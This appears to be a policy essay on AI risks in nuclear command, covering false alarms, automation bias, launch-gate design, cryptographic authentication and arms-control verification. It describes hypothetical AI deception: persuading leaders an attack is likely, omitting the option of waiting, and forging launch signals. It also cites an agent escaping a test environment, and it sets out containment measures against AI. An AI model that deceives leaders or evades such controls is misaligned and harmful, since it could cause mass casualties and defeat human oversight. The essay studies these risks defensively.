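A false warning is the most direct way for an AI to mislead people into ordering a launch. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from much simpler machines. Trained models add another difficulty because the data they learn from in peacetime differ from the data they would receive in a crisis. Messmer identifies this difference as a key obstacle to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. A model trained on test launches and uneventful peacetime data has never encountered the jamming and unusual troop movements that might come before a real attack.

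People can also put too much trust in a good warning system. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Its makers might call it 99.9% reliable, but the chance that a particular warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If p is the chance of an attack that day, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives this chance as pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The table applies the formula to a quiet day, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack, and to a day in a severe crisis, with a one-in-100 chance.

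| Evidence of an attack | Chance it is real on a quiet day | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 49% | 99.99% |
| Two sensors that share the cause of 1% of their false alarms | 8% | 99.9% |

A reading from one sensor that is almost worthless as evidence of an attack on a quiet day is nearly conclusive in a crisis. An AI could therefore make an ordinary false alarm convincing by persuading leaders beforehand that an attack was likely, without tampering with the sensors. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack.

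Fabricated messages and video could change that context. Shanahan expects adversaries to use AI to influence senior leaders, for example by faking statements from their counterparts or planting disinformation that distorts strategic warning indicators. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. A fake video of an enemy leader announcing an attack could make officials more likely to believe a false alarm from a faulty radar.

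An AI can also mislead by what it leaves out. If planners use it to prepare a leader's options, it might omit the option of waiting, or rank a conventional response so low that nobody discusses it. The leader would then choose freely, but without considering the best choice. Some of the bills before Congress would allow this, since they let an AI propose nuclear targets for a person to approve.

Faster weapons make all these errors harder to catch. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. That probably overstates the loss for a country with early-warning satellites, whose infrared sensors can detect the rocket that launches the glider. But a glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radars detect it later. Such a country would therefore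 mostly lose time in which radar could have shown that a satellite warning was false.

### Slovic and Lin's argument

Correct information can also lead to a terrible decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. The AI would only have to add speed and volume to existing weaknesses in human judgement. It would not have to launch anything, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

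One of those weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another is that people focused on an urgent goal, such as saving troops, can overlook larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war.

Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which the United States could end sooner, and without losing more troops, by destroying a major city with a nuclear weapon. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and still 27.6% among those told it would kill two million.

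The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, while about 35% chose the smaller one, so 40% in total chose a nuclear option. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable. This effect appears to have been modest, because support for the smaller strike was only a few points higher than when it was the only nuclear option. Total support for a nuclear strike still rose, so whoever writes the list of options can influence the choice without stating anything false.

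The survey asked members of the public about an imaginary war, and their answers are a poor guide to what a president and advisers would do in a real one. It also did not involve AI, so the link to AI is Slovic and Lin's inference. They describe a hypothetical exercise in which an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. A more accurate AI would not prevent that mistake, because the detection was already right. They therefore call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses when AI adds to the pressure to act.

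### Experiments on automation bias

A false output is more dangerous the more readily people accept it. Researchers study two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, usually received a suggestion from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change their minds. The researchers chose at random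 whether the suggestion was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Most national leaders probably belong to the group that knows a little, which is a concern for nuclear decisions.

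Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
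|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 3.9% figure understates how often wrong advice misled the cadets, because it also counts rounds in which the AI gave none. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in 12 switched to its answer. The last row, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as widespread algorithm aversion, probably includes many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, since the totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

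Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This is more troubling than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they treat it as well-calibrated trust, because the description had no bearing on whether the advice in the experiment was right. The military would put a nuclear warning system into service only after extensive testing, so trained officers might be especially willing to believe it when it failed.

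A system's good record could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make its errors rarer but leave operators less prepared to catch them.

The cadets were volunteers looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. The members of the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would notice an attack the system had missed. No comparable experiment has tested heads of state.

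Events in the war with Iran suggest that checks can also fail because there are too few people to make them. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Shanahan, a retired general, said that no command had an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. By 2017 the jobs were already hard to fill. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing raised a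 related concern, that people cannot keep up with the machines they are supposed to check.

### How AI could prevent a mistaken launch

The opposing argument is that better analysis would stop false alarms before they reached a leader. Agahi writes that an AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. The second check might have exposed the failing chip in 1980. Shanahan accepts that more consistent detection could be stabilising, but expects the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the benefits.

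Distrusting a machine can be deadly too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

AI might also give leaders more time, though probably not much. Warning teams take about three minutes in Blair's timetable, so even instant analysis would give the president only ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. The extra time is worth having, but faster analysis would not delay the missiles or help radars detect them sooner.

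These benefits are most convincing when the AI checks a warning that people can also assess in other ways. A state could get many of them by using AI mainly to look for reasons to doubt a warning. A mistake by the AI would then probably delay the response to a real attack, which is a serious problem for missiles in silos but a small one for submarines at sea.

### Remedies

Most of the proposed remedies combine equipment with a rule about how people use it.

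| Remedy | Technical or policy |
|---|---|
| Two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack | Technical, plus a policy of waiting for the second |
| One warning channel stays free of AI | Technical, plus a policy of staffing it |
| Each claim carries a label showing its source | Policy, supported by technical records |
| Trained staff argue against the warning | Policy |
| Forces do not need an order within minutes | Policy, but it requires weapons that can survive an attack |

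**Independent sensors.** The United States checks infrared satellite warnings against radar, which guards against errors such as sunlight on clouds, since that produces no radar echo. But a president can order a launch before the radars report. A rule against launching before the second confirmation would prevent this, but the country would lose some silo-based missiles if the attack were real and the radars failed or were attacked.

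Operators also need to be able to see the two sensors' readings separately. If one AI merges both streams and passes on only its conclusion, a single fault can produce a false confirmation.

Staff found that the 1979 alarm was false by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations. A state could preserve the ability to make such checks by keeping a channel without AI, with separate displays, separate communications and operators who interpret the data themselves. Staffing this channel would be harder than equipping it, because the operators would need regular practice at a job that an AI normally does faster, and a budget office might see them as an unnecessary expense.

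**Labelled sources.** Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a label might have led someone to question the report about the Chinese ship sooner. But a label that says only "AI" may not be enough, because the West Point cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as for an AI (6.5%). A more useful label would list the evidence behind each claim so that readers could check it.

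Governments would first have to find out where AI already informs nuclear decisions. Shanahan warns that decision-makers may not know when it has shaped their understanding of events. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review that takes AI into account, and such a review could uncover these hidden inputs.

**Trained dissent.** A commander could assign an officer to argue that each warning is false, and run drills in which the AI is sometimes wrong. The cadets' results give some support for training, although the study could not show that training caused the difference. Dissent also depends on a leader who will listen. *The influence of psychological factors in the search for strategic stability* observes that authoritarian leaders are freer to act on their own psychological tendencies. An officer may see little benefit in contradicting such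 a leader.

The most effective remedy is a nuclear posture that gives leaders more time, so that nobody has to respond to a warning within minutes. A false warning of Russian missiles is exposed within about half an hour, when nothing lands, and a state that can wait that long does not need to work out why its AI was wrong. A fabricated plan for a future attack would not be exposed in the same way, but the state would have days or weeks to check it.

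Waiting also gives advisers a chance to change their minds. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its early days. President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

A government can choose this posture without any new software, but it needs confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI could weaken that confidence. Shanahan warns that a state might strike first if it thought an enemy could reliably track its submarines and mobile launchers. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers already fear American AI could make such tracking possible. If China responds by preparing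 to launch sooner, its leaders will have less time to notice a false warning, even if their own command system never uses AI.

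## What a launch barrier would need, and how other states could check it

No government has published a design for a launch barrier, but the accidents and failure rates described so far suggest seven requirements for one. Each requirement guards against a particular failure and relies on an assumption that nobody can fully prove. Each also makes "always" harder to achieve, because it gives a genuine order one more way to fail.

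| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Assumption it leaves | Cost in "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gate with fixed rules, out of any AI's reach | An AI sends the launch signal itself | No other route leads to the missile | The gate may break |
| Physical acts by people at separate places | One person or one machine acts alone | Nobody has copied the people's keys or coerced them | Too few people may survive or hear the order |
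| One-way data links | An AI that monitors the gate tampers with it | The link really is one-way | Technicians have to travel to make repairs |
| Safeguards of different kinds | One flaw opens the whole barrier | The safeguards share no hidden weakness | Any one of them may block a genuine order |
| Control of suppliers and updates | Someone plants a fault in a part or a program | Inspectors would find it | Repairs and improvements take longer |
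| Authenticated orders | Someone forges an order | Nobody has stolen the keys | A lost or outdated key blocks a genuine order |
| No launch because of silence | A broken link looks like an attack | Crews follow the same rule | An enemy who cuts every link may prevent retaliation |

### The gate and the people who open it

The gate should be nearly as simple as the 24-state example, so that engineers can check everything it might do. It would open only for a valid order combined with actions by people at two places. It should sit at the missile, because crews can launch Minuteman missiles from underground control centres or from an aircraft, and these routes meet only there.

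That is a problem because the officers who turn the keys are miles away. A key on a submarine can physically close the launch circuit, but a key in a distant control centre can only send a signal down a cable. An AI that controlled the cable could imitate that signal.

One solution is for the human act to supply a secret that no computer holds. Each crew would keep a card in a safe, and the gate would need information from two crews' cards. Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of five crews has a card holding one point on that line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. Even an AI that had taken over the whole network would lack the secret until people at two places inserted their cards. The cards would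 have to change after each use, since a machine could record the secret and send it again.

With spare crews, the gate weakens "always" less. Suppose each crew has a 90% chance of surviving an attack and receiving the order. If the gate needs both of two crews, a genuine order succeeds 81% of the time, but if it needs any two of five, the order succeeds 99.95% of the time. Spare crews also slightly weaken "never", because five crews form ten pairs that might wrongly act together, instead of just one.

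### Links that carry data one way

Headquarters will want to know whether its gates are working, and an AI might be good at spotting early signs of wear. A one-way link lets the AI read data from a gate without being able to send signals back. The link is usually an optical fibre with a light source at the gate's end and only a light sensor at the other.

The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute and the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, calls for an air gap between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. An air gap means there is no electronic connection, so people have to carry information across. An order still has to reach the gate, which can limit the danger by accepting only messages of one fixed length and format.

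Nobody could repair such a gate remotely. If each gate in a force of 400 missiles broke down once in ten years, and a technician took two days to reach and fix it, one missile would be out of action about one day in five. That is a small loss for a large force, but it could matter more to a state with 20 missiles, which might have others out of service at the same time.

### Combining different safeguards

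Adding a second gate in series makes a wrongful launch less likely but blocks more genuine orders. Engineers can make up for this by building a second complete route beside the first. The table assumes that each gate opens for one false signal in 1,000, blocks one genuine order in 1,000, and fails independently.

| Arrangement | Lets a false signal through | Blocks a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
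| One gate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two gates in series | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two such pairs side by side, either of which can launch | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Four gates therefore do much better than one on both counts, but these figures would not hold if all four were identical, because of common-cause failures. Each pair could combine an electronic gate with a mechanical one from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one design would not open the barrier. But both pairs would use the same two designs, so a flaw that made every electronic gate reject a genuine order would block both routes. Avoiding that would take four different designs, each with its own proofs and spare parts.

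### Suppliers and updates

A saboteur in a factory could defeat a perfect design by altering the chips. To guard against this, inspectors can buy more chips than they need, cut open a random sample and install the rest. If 5% of the chips in a large batch are altered, a sample of 60 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if only one chip in a batch of 500 is altered, inspectors who sample 60 will miss it 88% of the time, and one bad chip might be enough for one launch. This is another reason to buy the second gate from a different supplier.

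The gate's program should be stored in memory that no electrical signal can rewrite, so that changing it requires replacing a part with two technicians present. Other equipment in the network will need software updates, and a digital signature can show who issued them. Stern (2026) lists the methods approved for American national security systems, including two reserved for signing software and firmware. A signature doesn't show that an update is correct, so the operator would also need to check the new version before installing it.

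### When communications fail

The safest rule is never to treat silence as an order, so the gate stays shut when it receives no signal. Communication links can fail for reasons other than an attack, as they might have done at Thule in 1968.

Of all the requirements, this one most weakens the "always" assurance that weapons will launch when properly ordered, because an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying every link or killing everyone entitled to send an order. Adding more links and more places to send orders from would help. A state could also delegate authority to people in advance, as Britain does with its sealed letters, but that leaves the crew as the only barrier.

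A compromise would be to keep the missing secret on the submarine in a safe that opens only after several days without contact. People would still have to decide on a launch and carry it out. That delay is acceptable for a submarine but probably not for a missile in a silo.

### How to authenticate an order

Authentication shows that an order came from someone who held the right key. Many computer systems do this with digital signatures. The sender produces a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Forging a signature would mean solving a mathematical problem that would take known methods far too long, but nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist.

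AI has made that gap more worrying. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found in July with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

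The companies urged a faster move to the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. But these standards also rest on unproved assumptions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research had left Anthropic "somewhat less confident in the math" behind two of them, although it had found no practical way to break them.

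Outsiders don't know which cryptographic methods protect launch orders. In April, the Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) warned that quantum computing threatens the cryptography that secures the Pentagon's "critical mission functions", which could include nuclear command. A state might struggle to tell whether a reported cryptographic attack is real. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking whether it recovers keys, but that experts often have to check subtler improvements.

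Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's more hopeful view that this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. That exception matters for a launch gate because the gate may stay in service for decades.

#### One-time authentication

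A gate can avoid this weakness by using an authentication method that doesn't rely on hard mathematical problems. Such a method limits a forger's chance of success however much computing power the forger has. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, developed much of the theory from the 1970s onwards, and Mark Wegman and Larry Carter of IBM published an efficient version in 1981.

In a simple version, the sender and the gate share two secret numbers, a and b, and the order is a number, m. The sender calculates a × m + b, divides the result by a fixed prime p, and attaches the remainder to the order as a tag. The gate repeats the calculation and rejects the order if its remainder doesn't match the tag.

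Suppose p is 7, a is 3 and b is 5. For order 2, the sum is 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so the tag is 4. An eavesdropper who sees order 2 with tag 4 can narrow the secret numbers to seven pairs. The table shows the tag each pair would give order 5.

| a | b | Tag for order 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
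| 6 | 6 | 1 |

Each of the seven possible tags appears once, so a forger who wants to send order 5 has one chance in seven of guessing the right tag. A better computer doesn't help, because the intercepted message contains no information about which row is right.

A real system would use a much larger prime. With one near 2^40, the tag is 40 bits long and each guess has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right. If the gate allows three tries, the forger's total chance is about 3 in a trillion. Even unlimited computing power would not give an AI better odds than random guessing.

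Longer orders need a longer key. An emergency action message of 150 characters, at six bits per character, would fill 23 blocks of 40 bits. The simplest scheme uses one secret number for each block plus one final number, which makes a key of 120 bytes. A submarine could easily carry thousands of these keys.

Each key can protect only one order, because anyone who saw two different orders with tags from the same key could work out the key with school algebra. Exercises therefore need their own keys, and the gate has to erase each key after use so that nobody can reuse an old order.

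#### What authentication costs in "always"

A limit of three tries could block genuine orders. Suppose a crew has to type the 150 characters and mistypes one character in 300. About 39% of attempts would contain a mistake, and all three tries would fail about 6% of the time. An attacker could also send junk to use up the tries before the genuine order arrived.

A longer tag protects better than a strict limit on tries. A 64-bit tag would be just four characters longer, and the gate could allow a million tries while giving a forger only about 5 chances in 100 trillion.

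#### Stolen keys

The guarantee fails if someone steals the key. One-time authentication is more exposed to theft than signatures, because the gate has to hold the same secret key as the sender, so a thief who opened one gate could forge orders to it. Giving every missile different keys would limit the damage. With signatures, the gate holds only a public key, which can't be used to forge orders.

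A state could require an order to carry both a signature and a one-time tag. A forger would have to steal a key and break the mathematics behind the signature. A genuine order would have to pass both checks, so a fault in either would block it.

Keys should also be kept away from any AI at the sending end, because they could be stolen. The device that produces tags should be separate from the computers that draft and relay orders, and a person should read each order before entering it into the device. An AI could then relay a launch order without being able to create a valid one. This would close much of the gap that the existing locks leave when an AI handles both the message and the codes.

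Otto reports that the National Security Agency's December advisory gives the ability to replace cryptography as much importance as its strength. A fixed gate does badly by that standard because technicians would have to visit every missile to change its cryptographic method. One-time authentication largely avoids the problem because advances in mathematics cannot weaken it and operators need to replace only the keys.

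### Fail-safe reviews

Most of the remaining assumptions are about the actual equipment, so someone has to inspect it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. Congress mandated a US review in 2021. Such reviews can lead to new hardware. An earlier one, led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s, helped prompt the decision to put coded controls on submarine missiles.

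In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues recommended that future reviews cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. The "AI-informed" reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed in September 2026 would cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as the command system.

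A useful review would trace every route by which a signal could reach a missile and find every computer that can read or change a key. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight areas where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise. Communications deserves particular attention because it includes automatic message routing. The Federation also warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for maintenance is gradually used for more sensitive work. Reviewers need to repeat the review because a single one would miss this.

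Qualified reviewers may be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The review team would need people from both groups, and few of the AI specialists have the security clearances they would need.

Support for such reviews extends beyond the West. The Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing, was one of five organisations that issued the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* in February 2026. Reviews are among the easiest measures to agree on because each state can review its own forces without showing anyone the results, but for the same reason they do little to reassure a rival.

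### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association's proposal for firebreaks is now a joint project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the network's *Firebreaks*, the partners aim to produce a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for AI safety and security in nuclear operations.

Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes firebreaks most clearly, as layers of barriers that would keep AI tools from reaching data or functions beyond their authorised role. Gryazin cites an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and got into outside infrastructure. Gryazin writes that the incident shows assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it doesn't show that a language model could break into a nuclear command system.

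A launch barrier would be the last barrier before the missile. Others could be placed earlier in the process, for example between an AI that analyses radar data and the device that authenticates orders. The compartments that protected DARPA's helicopter worked in a similar way. Barriers near the warning system are harder to design, because that system's purpose is to pass information to the people who decide whether to launch, and a barrier that blocked a false warning might also block a true one.

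### Why a rival would be hard to convince

A barrier can prevent a mistaken launch even if no other country believes it exists. But a state that suspects its rival of automating launches may keep its own forces ready to fire within minutes. Both would be safer if the rival could show that its barrier was real.

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can measure what harm an AI system might do.

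A launch gate is easier to inspect than an AI because it is a physical object with a small, fixed program. But the owner could replace the program or add a wire that bypasses the gate after the inspectors left. And if a rival's inspectors examined the launch system thoroughly enough to rule out a second route to the missile, they would learn how the system works and perhaps how to disable it.

The diplomatic setting is also poor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania policy institute that produced it, nevertheless thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements. It has begun a project to find measures that China and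 the United States might both accept.

### Declarations

A declaration is the easiest way to reassure a rival, but the least convincing. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states publish their plans for AI in nuclear forces, perhaps supported by a UN Security Council declaration. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they think could be achieved soon because no such system is thought to be in operation. To prevent evasion, the ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

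Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons opposed even a simple promise of human control, because they feared it would make using nuclear weapons seem legitimate if a human made the decision. Their objections led the United States to drop the promise from a 2023 declaration on military AI. The worry is understandable, but states can promise not to automate launches without approving of any launch, and careful wording could make this explicit.

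Declarations can still be useful without inspections. A state's own officials and engineers can cite a declaration if someone proposes to break it, and the declaration makes a violation more politically damaging if it leaks.

### Demonstrations and random inspections

A state could go further by publishing its gate's design. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the gate were built on that principle, the state could publish its proof too, and the rival's experts could check both.

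In December 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton set a precedent for this kind of openness by describing the new American weapon locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. Each side gains if the other's weapons are harder to launch by mistake. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation on coded locks as a model for joint work on AI risks.

The owner could show that the real gates match the published design by making them in pairs and letting inspectors pick one from each pair at random to take apart. The owner would install the other. The inspectors would never touch an installed gate, so they could not sabotage it. An owner who rigged one gate in each of ten pairs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection, but the chance would be 1 in 2 if only a single gate were rigged.

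Keeping track of the gates after installation is harder. Seals could reveal tampering, and a sensor could report that a seal was intact, but the owner would worry that the sensor might also be reporting something else. Simmons encountered this problem in the late 1970s, when American officials were considering sensors that would let the Soviet Union count missiles without learning which silos held them. He found that a proposed method of authenticating the sensors' messages left room for about ten hidden bits, enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

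### Zero-knowledge verification

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version that would let inspectors confirm that a warhead matches a genuine reference warhead without revealing its design.

The inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that the reference warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If that total is 5,000 and the reference would add 1,800 counts at one detector, the owner loads 3,200 there. If the warhead matches the reference, the inspectors see 5,000 at every detector, apart from small random variations, and learn nothing about the design. A fake warhead would produce uneven totals. The owner can't adjust the starting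 counts to suit a fake, because the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the reference and which on the warhead under test.

A similar comparison might show that an installed gate matches a reference gate without revealing the gate's layout. This would be less useful than it is for warheads, because the rival also needs to know that no second route to the missile exists, and measuring the gate cannot show that.

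### Technical talks

Experts can discuss these problems before their governments are ready to allow inspections. From January 2022 to December 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Strategic Foresight Group ran a dialogue among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experts met in person four times, and military officials and AI specialists attended the last meeting, in Geneva. According to the Future of Life Institute, the governments' own dialogue on nuclear risks did not cover AI.

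The framework that grew out of the experts' dialogue puts off transparency to "a distant future" because algorithms are harder to inspect than missiles. It starts with more modest steps, including regular technical meetings on whether states are keeping to agreed principles, common testing standards, and a fast way to communicate if an AI in a nuclear command system malfunctions. Su and colleagues similarly suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be especially useful for India and Pakistan.

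Talks of this kind could settle what a gate should do, and therefore what an inspector would look for, but they can't show that anyone has built one. They also depend on experts who know their own country's systems, and one of the obstacles the framework lists is a lack of clarity within each of the five states about how AI might enter nuclear command.

Safeguards are easiest for a rival to verify when they are physical and slow to reverse. If a state stores its warheads several miles from its missiles, inspectors or satellites have some chance of detecting when it moves them, and the move takes time. Gryazin favours measures that add time to nuclear decisions, and separate storage is one of the strongest. It also greatly weakens "always", since an attack might destroy the missiles before the warheads arrived. A gate inside the missile would reduce readiness far less, but a rival would have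 to take much of the evidence for it on trust.
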